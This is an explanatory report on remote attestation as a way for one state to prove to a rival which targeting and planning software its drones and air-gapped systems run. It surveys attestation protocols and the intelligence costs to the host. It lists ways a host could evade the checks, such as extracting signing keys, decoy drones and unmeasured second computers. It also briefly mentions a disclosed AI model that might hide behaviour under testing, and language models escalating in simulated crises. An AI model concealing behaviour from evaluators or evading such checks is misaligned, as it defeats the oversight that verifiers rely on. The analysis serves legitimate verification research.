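# Proving to a foreign verifier what software runs on air-gapped and field-deployed military systems

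## What attestation proves and why it needs a connection

In remote attestation, a computer sends signed fingerprints of its software to a distant party, which compares them with the fingerprints it expects. A company can use it to decide whether a laptop may join the office network, and a bank can use it before accepting a transaction from another machine. In arms control, a state that has promised to limit what its weapons decide on their own might be able to use it to let a rival check which decision software those weapons run.

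Attestation is poorly suited to military systems because it usually requires a two-way connection, with the verifier sending the computer a message and waiting for a reply. Many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the outside world, and a drone in the field can lose its radio link at any moment.

Suppose state A has disclosed two programs to state B. One is the targeting software on A's drones, which waits for an operator's approval before every strike. The other runs on an air-gapped planning system that proposes targets to a headquarters staff. B has read both programs and accepts them, but it still lacks proof that the systems run these programs and no others once its experts have gone home. A is the *host*, the state that owns and operates the systems and may be tempted to cheat. B is the *verifier*, which checks the evidence. An international body could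 also be the verifier.

Older treaties could rely on things that inspectors can measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from outside. Inspectors distinguished them with a neutron detector (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No such measurement can distinguish a drone that waits for approval from one that doesn't.

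### Fingerprints, signatures and start-up

A *fingerprint* is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any bit of the file does. Only the holder of a secret key can make a *digital signature*, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. The *root of trust* is the small piece of hardware and code that takes the first fingerprints and holds the signing key. Nothing beneath it on the device can check it, so if it fails, none of the evidence can be trusted.

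*Measured start-up*, or measured boot, extends that trust upwards: each program takes the fingerprint of the next one before handing over control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose read-only code measures the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), which then measures the core of the operating system. The read-only code signs its measurement or locks it away so that the bootloader cannot change it. For A's drones, the chain must also cover the targeting program and the weights of any AI model inside it (the numbers that determine how the model responds).

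*Reference values* are the fingerprints that B expects to see. B computes them from the disclosed software, which works only if B can compile A's source code into machine code that is bit-for-bit identical to what A installs.

Measured boot is easily confused with secure boot, and the difference matters to B. Under secure boot, the device checks the manufacturer's signature on each program and halts if a check fails. Measured boot only keeps a record and never halts the device (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*). Secure boot protects A against intruders but does little for B, because A or its contractor holds the signing key and can sign a second, undisclosed version at any time, so B needs the record that measured boot keeps.

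D'Onghia and Lioy warn that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the signatures in common use today. This matters for weapons with long service lives and for evidence stored for years before anyone reads it. The replacement schemes they compare produce signatures of 666 to almost 50,000 bytes, and the largest would burden a weak radio link.

### One exchange, step by step

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from RFC 9334, an informational document by Birkholz and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical specifications for the internet. It defines roles and messages but does not specify protocols. The *attester* is the device being checked, here one of A's drones. The *verifier* judges its evidence. The *relying party* acts on that judgement, and here it is B's government, which has to decide whether to go on trusting the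 agreement. An *endorser* vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, and a *reference value provider* supplies the expected fingerprints. The manufacturer typically fills both of these roles.

With a drone on the ground and a working connection, one exchange goes like this:

1. B computes the reference values from the disclosed software. It obtains the endorser's signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a genuine root of trust, and it writes an appraisal policy: which fingerprints it will accept and how old they may be.
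2. The drone starts. Each program measures the next, and the root of trust stores the fingerprints.
3. B sends a *challenge*, a fresh random number that A could not have predicted.
4. The root of trust signs the stored fingerprints together with the challenge. This signed report is the *evidence*.
5. The drone sends the evidence to B. B checks the signature against the endorsed key, checks that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with the reference values.
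6. B's technical team passes the result to B's government, which treats the drone as unproven until a good result arrives.

The challenge prevents replay. Without it, A could record one good report, install different software and send B the recording from then on.

If an international body does the checking, it could give A a signed result to show to every party to the agreement. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a citizen likewise gets a passport from one authority and presents it to others.

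A real drone may well carry several computers, perhaps one to fly it and another to interpret the camera image. Birkholz and colleagues call this a composite device. One lead component collects evidence from the others and adds a report on how the whole device is laid out. B should care about the layout as much as the fingerprints, because a computer missing from the report could be the one that picks the targets.

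### Showing that evidence is recent

*Freshness* is the assurance that evidence describes the device now, or at a known time. Birkholz and colleagues describe three common ways to provide it. The connection each method needs can be worked out from the messages it requires, though they do not sort the methods this way.

| Method | What must reach the device | What must leave it | Link needed |
|---|---|---|---|
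| Challenge | A new random number for each report | Evidence, soon afterwards | Two-way |
| Trusted time | Nothing, once its clock is right | Evidence with a signed time | One-way, outward; none while the evidence waits in storage |
| Periodic marker | Each new marker | Evidence that includes the latest marker | One-way inward for markers, one-way outward for evidence; no round trip |

The arithmetic is simplest for the challenge. Let *S* be the moment when B sends it and *R* the moment when B judges the evidence, both on B's own clock. The evidence passes if

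*R* − *S* < *T*,

where *T* is the greatest age that B will accept. A's clock plays no part. But the test dates only the signature, and the device may have taken the fingerprints long before, at start-up. To cover that gap B has to add the interval between the moment *M* when the device measured its software and the moment *G* when it generated the evidence:

(*R* − *S*) + (*G* − *M*) < *T*.

Suppose the planning system last started forty days ago and answers a challenge within ten seconds. The evidence is at most ten seconds old by the first test but about forty days old by the second. B learns the forty-day figure only from the device, so it still has to trust the device's clock for it.

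With trusted time, the device signs the time along with the fingerprints and needs no input from B. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected processing environments have no clock of their own and cannot trust the one outside. They also describe a way to combine trusted time with a challenge, for devices whose clock is tamper-proof but runs ahead or behind. One exchange with a challenge establishes the difference, and the device can then produce any number of dated reports without another challenge. This looks like the best fit for a system that B's inspectors can visit only occasionally. It also suits self-measurements, the fingerprints that a device takes of itself on a schedule and stores for later.

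With the periodic marker, or epoch ID, a distributor broadcasts a new marker at intervals, and every device puts the latest one into its evidence. One marker can serve a whole fleet, and a drone only has to receive it. For arms control the method has a serious gap, because a marker sets an earliest date for the evidence but no latest one. If B first receives evidence with Monday's marker on Friday, A may have produced it on Thursday, on a drone that it had cleaned up for the purpose. An attacker who delays the markers on their way to the verifier can also make old evidence pass as fresh, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a transport able to detect dropped or reordered markers does not prevent this. B can avoid this second attack by issuing the markers itself.

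### Two systems that cannot answer

A air-gaps its planning system because it worries about what might get in or leak out. A challenge would bring a rival's data into this classified network, and evidence would send data out to the rival, so A's security officers will probably refuse both. Trusted time removes the need for the challenge, but the evidence still has to leave the network.

The drone has a connection only some of the time. An enemy may jam the signal, or the crew may keep the radio silent to avoid revealing the drone's position. If the drone strikes its target or the enemy shoots it down, the device that held the key and the fingerprints is destroyed.

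In commercial systems, the relying party distrusts a device until it sees proof, so a laptop that fails to answer stays off the network. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a hardware watchdog that forces a machine to restart when fresh results stop arriving. B can't impose either consequence on A's drone, and in wartime many unanswered challenges will have innocent causes. If B counted every unanswered challenge as a violation, it would keep accusing an honest host, but if it excused them all, a dishonest host could cheat whenever its drones stopped answering. Any workable arrangement therefore has to let the device make evidence while disconnected and deliver it later.

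### When the owner is the suspect

Attestation is mostly used by people who want their own machines to be clean. A company checks its laptops because malware may have got into them, and its staff, suppliers and security team all want the check to succeed. Between A and B, however, the verifier suspects the machine's owner.

Attestation researchers have considered untrustworthy holders. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases, such as with mobile phones, a device's user or owner must not be able to extract its keys. They also describe a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret, possibly even from the customer whose device runs it. In these cases, though, the manufacturer is on the checking side. It arranged for the key to be in the device, and its opponent is a customer. Here the holder is A, a state with laboratories. A has the drone for the drone's whole service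 life and may well have chosen the company that made the chip. The manufacturer that would normally act as endorser and supply the reference values could be A's own contractor.

A host in that position can do things that malware cannot:

- It could extract the signing key from the chip and then sign whatever fingerprints it liked on an ordinary computer.
- It could keep one clean drone in a hangar to answer the challenges meant for the others.
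- It could leave the measured computer alone and add a second one that makes the real decisions.
- It could load the disclosed software for an inspection and replace it the next day.

Freshness helps against the last of these if A cannot predict when B will ask. It does not help against a stolen key, because whoever holds the key can sign a fresh challenge.

Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may trust devices on its own premises and distrust devices that belong to others, because physical possession makes many attacks possible. The protections they name for highly protected systems are meant to resist an attacker who opens the chip, disturbs its power supply or clock, injects faults, or reads secrets from its radio emissions and power use. B would want all of these protections, in a chip that A had no chance to prepare. It is much harder to judge whether they would stop a state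 with years to try than whether they would stop someone who has stolen a phone.

### What a match leaves open

Even if every step works, B learns only which software the drone loaded, not whether that software behaves well. B has to judge that by reading and testing the disclosed copy, and attestation then lets it apply the judgement to the drones in the field. If B misses a fault, every attested drone has it.

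This gap is large for AI models. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no verification method for AI can yet detect harmful outcomes before they happen, and that attempts to interpret a neural network's inner workings are not yet mature enough to convince experts generally. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five off-the-shelf language models play the leaders of nations in simulated crises. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly. Those models are old now and the crises were invented, so the result is weak evidence about any particular weapon, but it does show why a complete copy of a model does not reveal how the model will act. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* draws a comparison with malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment. If a disclosed model behaved like that,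 attestation would correctly confirm that A had installed it but would not reveal the hidden behavior.

The fingerprints also don't cover everything. Start-up measurements describe a program as it loads, and somebody could alter it in memory afterwards. D'Onghia and Lioy distinguish integrity at load time from integrity while the system runs, and they point to a component of the Linux operating system that can keep measuring files during operation. A simpler way to avoid detection is to change a file that nobody measures. For example, a single setting might switch off the approval step without changing the program or its fingerprint. Birkholz and colleagues allow configuration data in evidence, so A and B could include such settings, but they would have to agree on the list, and A will have reasons to keep it short.

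### Treaties and talks at the end of 2026

No treaty appears to oblige a state to prove to a rival what software its weapons run. Even nuclear arms control, where adversaries have been checking each other the longest, has lost ground. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Fujimoto and Benz, writing five years later, still consider arms control unprepared for AI and say it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by being open with each other without agreeing to limits. A trial of attestation on one or two systems would be one such measure.

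Governments have been wary even of general principles. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. One of its 20 principles was to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", a much smaller disclosure than A has made to B.

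The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states instead agreed that a group of experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Whether the instrument should be binding will remain open until 2028, so a duty to prove compliance is further off.

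The United States and China have moved a little closer on AI, mostly verbally. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. Trump said of American AI at the time, "I'm not looking to open it up." The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unconfirmed whether they held a formal round of the dialogue that month.

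The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later, Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. A claims roughly the same for its drones. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 28 November neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

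## What a connection to a rival can cost the host

State A may be willing to prove what its drones run but still refuse to connect them to B, because the connection would give B more than software fingerprints. Each report shows that a particular device was switched on and answered at a particular time. A report sent by radio also shows roughly where the device was. B may own some of the equipment that carries the reports.

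The connection could harm A in four ways. B could find out where A's forces are and how ready they are, get into A's network, learn enough about the software to defeat it, or use the times when evidence arrives or stops to decide when to attack. A remedy for one harm often does nothing for the others, and some remedies weaken the evidence.

### Location and readiness

A drone that answers a challenge by radio reveals its position to anyone with direction-finding equipment. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the equipment needs only the signal, not its content. A wired connection reveals less, but the response time still sets a maximum distance to the device. The signal has to travel both ways, and light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from B's equipment. A can remove most of this information by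 routing all answers through one relay and holding each for a random time.

The number of drones reporting is harder to hide. Suppose A has 200 drones, each with its own signing key, and about 150 report in an ordinary week. If 195 report one week, B can guess that A is preparing for something. If a drone signs with the same key at a northern base in March and a southern one in April, B can tell that it has moved. A could use group signatures, which show that some genuine drone signed without showing which one, but one unmodified drone could then answer for all the others. Some schemes let B count the different signers in one round without recognising them in the next. This prevents tracking but still shows B how many drones reported.

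Even the list of places to check is sensitive, because a state that proves a weapon is absent from its bases has to reveal where the bases are, and its rival can use that information for targeting (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*).

### A way into the network

A challenge may be only 32 bytes long, which leaves little room for an attack, but it would reach A's planning system through a network card, its driver and a program that unpacks the message. A malformed message could exploit a fault in any of them. Delivering the challenge on a USB stick also carries risk, because the computer must exchange data with the stick's built-in processor before it can open any files. Even messages that A's gateway rejects can help B, since the form of the rejection may show which software the gateway runs.

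Equipment that B supplies is riskier for A, because it could contain a radio or an undeclared function. If A builds the equipment, B has reason to suspect that it reports whatever A wants.

### Weaknesses in the software

Even after A has shown B its programs, a fingerprint gives B something new, which is confirmation that a drone still runs the exact version B has studied. Vaynman describes research in which small changes to an image, or specially designed stickers on a street sign, made AI classifiers misidentify them. At a 2019 colloquium held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Hava Siegelmann suggested that an adversary might make a tank look like a delivery truck in this way. B could take its time searching for such a pattern with A's own model, then use attestation to check that the drones still run that model before painting the pattern on its tanks. The pattern might fail in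 smoke or at an odd angle, but B would have the real model to practise on.

Fingerprints can also reveal short secrets. If a file contains only a whole-number setting from 1 to 100, B can compute all 100 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. That might tell B how certain the targeting program must be before it proposes a strike. A can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before taking the fingerprint, but then B can't check the setting unless A reveals the random number or proves the setting's value some other way.

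### Timing

If A's system sends a report every hour, B can take each one as a sign that things are normal. If A's crews go silent before an operation, the reports stop, which warns B even if it has never read one. Evidence that includes the time of the last restart may also show when the system is usually down for maintenance, and B could time an attack for those periods.

A can hide some of this by sending reports of equal length at fixed times, whatever the system is doing. That might work for a planning system in a bunker, but it would be much harder for a drone on a mission. A would also have to keep sending the reports through a war, since B would also learn something if they stopped.

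### The cameras in Iraq

Several of these harms seem to have occurred together in Iraq in the 1990s, over a link that carried legitimate messages. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. From 1993, UNSCOM monitored Iraqi sites with a camera system that grew to cover more than 300 installations. The main account of how the United States exploited that system is Gellman (1999), published in the Washington Post on 2 March.

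For the first three years, equipment at the sites recorded pictures and electricity use on magnetic tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio relay, almost instantly. According to Gellman, the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. Microwave links are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites because they run in narrow beams between hilltops, and the operatives placed some relays near important points in the military network. Little of the intercepted traffic concerned banned weapons.

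The US government did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his successor, Richard Butler, about the listening operation, though Gellman's sources say the CIA informed their American deputy, Charles Duelfer. One US official explained that the agencies did not want to depend on a multinational body that might not last. Officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms control, but judged discovery unlikely. The transmissions drew suspicion without anyone needing to decrypt them. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions, and reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be running a listening operation from the UN headquarters.

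The camera operation is easily confused with a separate one, in which inspectors used radio scanners to overhear the Iraqi units that were hiding weapons. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) was among the first to report it, on 6 January. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) cites officials who said that couriers took the intercepts to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States in 1996 and 1997. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, but Gellman quotes a memo of September 1996 in which Ekeus complained to the CIA's director that the commission could not see the data from three joint missions. The former inspector Scott Ritter told Lynch that the United States took over the whole operation in 1998, a claim Butler called completely false.

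The Clinton administration confirmed the scanner operation but never the hidden antennas. It argued that UNSCOM had asked for the help and that Iraq was to blame for having the same institutions guard both its weapons and its regime, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. In January a senior official had denied that the United States put its agents on UN teams, but in March spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat the denial. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who admitted gathering intelligence in support of UNSCOM but would not say whether information had been kept from UNSCOM. Ekeus didn't believe the story, because he said Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. The case rests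 on anonymous officials, documents that the newspaper described, and the spokesmen's refusal to repeat the denial. If Gellman is right, having physical custody of the equipment did not protect Iraq.

Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before the spying reports appeared, so the reports did not end the inspections. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Lynch notes that the strikes hit the home of the man in charge of Saddam Hussein's personal security and of hiding weapons, but found it unclear whether intercepted communications had helped planners choose the targets.

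The reports of spying damaged the chance of restarting inspections. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said such allegations would make future disarmament difficult if governments believed them, according to the transcript published by the United Nations (1999). An Iraqi ambassador said the allegations proved his country's grievances were justified, The Irish Times reported in *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges*. A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (Springer). The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new body in 1999, but by August 2000 there had still been no inspections, and Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) quotes a CIA report that found Iraq's programs difficult to assess without access on the ground.

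### Why the check itself can block a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats Iraq as one case of a general problem. Rivals could often save money by agreeing not to arm, but they rarely do. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a host could remove that fear by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections themselves endanger the host. The verifier has to see enough to catch cheating, but if it sees too much, it may gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

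Their model has a host that may arm in secret and a verifier that may respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. (In their paper the letters A and B are the other way round.) In each period the host can pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. If it tries, the verifier detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when the host opens itself to monitoring. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, and *G* what the host gains by arming successfully, compared with being punished. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, a deal can deter secret cheating only if

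[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the verifier detects it, times the reward that the host would then lose. The right side is what cheating is worth. With invented values of *S* = 2, *G* = 7.5, *k* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.1, the verifier has to detect 25% of attempts. If the host can arm faster, so that *λ* = 0.2, the verifier has to detect 62.5%. Software is an extreme case of fast arming, since A might load a different program onto a drone in minutes.

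The inequality sets the least monitoring the verifier can accept, and a second condition sets the most the host can accept. The more the host reveals, the better the verifier would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the verifier would rather exploit what it knows than keep its promise. The host foresees this and refuses to reveal that much. If the verifier's minimum is higher than the host's maximum, no deal is possible.

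The model implies that if monitoring gave the verifier no military advantage, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is the theoretical case for attestation, which is meant to raise *τ* while revealing as little else as possible to B.

The model assumes that the verifier never wrongly accuses an honest host. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises. Silent drones could raise the rate substantially, so the model is probably too optimistic about them.

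### Ships, factories and missiles

In Iraq, the trade-off was severe because weapons secrets and the regime's other secrets were in the same places. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide banned work, but he also lived in them, and the organisation that concealed weapons programs also protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. Washington took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. Nobody can test that, and Iraq planned to resume the programs once sanctions ended.

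Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had learned this, it would have doubted Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. A might also worry about revealing its weakness if half its drones no longer start.

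During the Cold War, talks on an arms freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded, after satellites allowed each side to count the other's missiles without entering its territory. Satellites were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because the missiles were small and moved on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final arrangement gave inspectors access to a single production facility, where a sensor detected banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. This is the most useful precedent for a designer of attestation, because inspectors could check the one thing both sides had agreed on, whether a missile was banned, and learned very little else.

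Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure doesn't estimate how much arming the trade-off caused, because they chose settings in which it arose and other disputes also divided these states.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues that whether new technology lets states verify more with less intrusion depends on the technology. Better satellites help because the host doesn't have to admit anyone. Inspection drones are riskier because one could leave its agreed route to look at something else, and the verifier might have to reveal its own technical secrets to prove that the drone had stayed on its route.

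Vaynman uses the term *demonstrable control* for the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to show the host that the limit holds. The host can confiscate a human inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera gives the host more control, because both sides can agree on its resolution and direction. Attestation could give it more still, since the host can specify the length and format of every outgoing message, although a device may be able to hide extra data in the random part of a signature. Vaynman also notes that both sides can more easily understand the risks of well-known, even outdated, technology. For the host's drones, that favours a simple, old chip with a published design over the newest one.

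She expects artificial intelligence to make agreements less likely overall. It can search images and intercepted signals faster, but its workings are secret and hard to explain, and a host can no longer be sure which pieces of information are safe to release. Her doubts about AI's reliability are several years old, but the worry about releasing information has grown as the systems have improved. That worry applies directly to attestation, because a seemingly harmless list of report times could become useful once B combines it with satellite pictures, shipping records and social media posts.

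### The sceptics' case

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, doubt that such an exchange could ever be fair. In their account, the law would make the United States keep an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. The same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory that an inspector could count. A cheating state also learns more than an honest one, because it keeps developing technology that the honest state has stopped studying. Detection does not guarantee a response either, since other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. They would rather deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment than negotiate limits with it.

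Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section that contains the argument about inventory. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument fits drones badly because Dodge and Hochberg are arguing against limits on what AI can do in general, whereas A has promised only to run a particular program, which attestation can check. Their other points do apply to drones. If A is honest and B cheats, A has exposed its drones to a rival and received worthless assurances in return. If B catches A cheating, no protocol can help B decide what to do about it.

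Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less hostile to arms control, but his argument is more awkward for a designer. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and back the declarations with tamper-evident records. Even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A host also has to allow for what a rival with better AI may work out from stored records years later.

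A host that fears these inferences releases less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the verifier's country point to the uncertainty and demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive checks and makes the host more afraid. Daley's example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than figures from technical experts. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

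Drones could set off the same cycle. B might ask for weekly reports, A might offer one a year for fear of being tracked, and B's parliament might then call the arrangement worthless. Daley also warns that a state expecting a lasting lead from its AI has little reason to accept any monitoring.

### Replies from those who expect a workable check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares these fears with what states have already accepted. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also allowed inspectors and equipment near secret objects. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement (those against the spread of weapons, those limiting US and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those banning tests) and found no known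 major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. This record can include only the failures that were discovered, but it is some evidence against the claim that rivals can never check each other.

Baker thinks secrecy concerns about AI could become manageable if researchers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them, and if states start with a limited system and extend it. He is writing about data centres with large numbers of specialised chips. A planning system at a known headquarters is in a fairly similar situation, but a drone is not, because its survival depends partly on B not knowing where it is today.

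As a remedy, Daley proposes making each monitoring channel *filterable*, so that the host can separate the answer about compliance from everything else and check what the verifier collected and kept. He wants testers to measure what leaks after many reports, and after a rival has combined them with other sources. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this could work against a hostile state when the object is a large computing cluster. He also wants both sides to test possible evasions against threats agreed in advance, so that opponents cannot keep inventing new ones. He says these measures would slow the cycle but would not end it.

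For A's two systems, the replies are persuasive about the content of the evidence but much less so about the channel that carries it. A signed fingerprint of a program that B has already read tells B little new, provided A handles short settings carefully. But hiding the text of a report does not hide a drone's radio signal or make a cable safe. A should therefore choose the channel before working out the details of the message.

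### Four kinds of connection compared

The table ranks four arrangements from 1 (least harmful to A) to 4 (most harmful). The ranks are judgements based on how each channel works, since nobody appears to have measured these harms side by side. The one-way link runs from A to B. Hand-carried media are disks or tapes that B's inspectors collect at intervals and that sometimes come back with new challenges on them.

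Having no connection is safest for A in every respect, but it gives B no evidence. A one-way link protects A better than hand-carried media against one harm, an incoming attack. A disk that returns to A's network can bring an attack with it, while a one-way link lets nothing in if its hardware works as intended. Most of that difference disappears if A uses each disk once and never takes it back. Collecting disks also brings people to the site, who could observe other things there. *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, a list of Iraqi complaints that nobody seems to have verified independently, alleges that UNSCOM staff photographed a barracks and a military train while working.

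| Harm to A | No connection | Hand-carried media | One-way link, outward | Live two-way link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B learns where forces are and how ready they are | 1: B has only its satellites and spies | 2: records are old, but collectors see the site | 3: B gets a steady count of working devices | 4: B can question any device and time its answer |
| B gets into the network | 1: no path through B's equipment | 3: a returning disk can carry an attack | 2: nothing comes in if the hardware works | 4: every challenge enters the network |
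| B learns how to defeat the software | 1: B doesn't know if the disclosed version is in use | 2: B learns which version ran earlier | 3: B learns which version runs now | 4: B can also send test messages and study the replies |
| B times an attack | 1: no reports to watch | 2: only a cancelled collection is a sign | 3: B notices when reports stop | 4: B can check just before it attacks |

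## Records a system makes of itself while no verifier is connected

Whichever channel A chooses, its planning system and drones will be out of B's reach most of the time. Only the devices themselves can supply evidence about those periods, so they have to fingerprint themselves on a schedule and store the results until B collects them.

*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a way for small unattended devices, such as sensors, to record measurements of their own software while no verifier is connected. The design is meant to catch malware that enters a device after one check and erases itself before the next. An inspected state could similarly load different software onto its own drones after one inspection and remove it before the next.

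### What the device writes down

ERASMUS separates measuring from collecting. At time *t* the device computes this record:

*M_t* = (*t*, *H*(*mem_t*), *MAC_K*(*t*, *H*(*mem_t*)))

Here *mem_t* is the content of the device's memory at time *t*, and *H* is the function that turns it into a fingerprint. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short code that only someone with the secret key *K* can compute. B also holds *K*, so B can recompute the code to check whether anyone has altered the time or the fingerprint. On the device, only the measuring program can read *K*, and no other software can change or interrupt that program.

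*T_M* is the time between two measurements, and *T_C* is the time between two collections. At each collection B asks for the newest *k* records, where *k* = *T_C* / *T_M*, rounded up, so that it receives each record once. If the device measures itself every hour and B collects every 90 days, *k* is 2,160. The device keeps its records in a ring of *n* slots and overwrites the oldest when the ring is full, so B has to return within *n* × *T_M*.

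The ring can sit in ordinary, unprotected storage. Malware can change a record, but it can't compute a matching code without *K*. Deleting a record leaves a gap in the schedule, and reordering is detectable because each record contains its own time. Carpent and colleagues call missing or altered records "self-incriminating". At collection, the device does almost no work because it only reads out stored records. It therefore doesn't need to check who is requesting them, since even a flood of false requests would create very little work.

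A shorter *T_M* leaves less time for a change to go unnoticed, and a shorter *T_C* lets B learn of it sooner. If B collects the records every 90 days, it learns of a change made on the first day about three months later. At collection, the newest record is at most *T_M* old, and half of *T_M* on average.

### A new measurement at collection

Carpent and colleagues also describe a variant, ERASMUS+OD, that adds an on-demand check. B sends a request with the current time and a code computed with *K*. The device checks both, measures itself again and returns the new record with the stored ones. Without these checks, an attacker could exhaust the device with false requests, because each measurement takes significant computing time.

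The new record is more useful to B than a more recent fingerprint because it shows that the device with the key is present and working, and it lets B compare the device's clock with its own at that moment. The disadvantage for A is that data from B enters the device.

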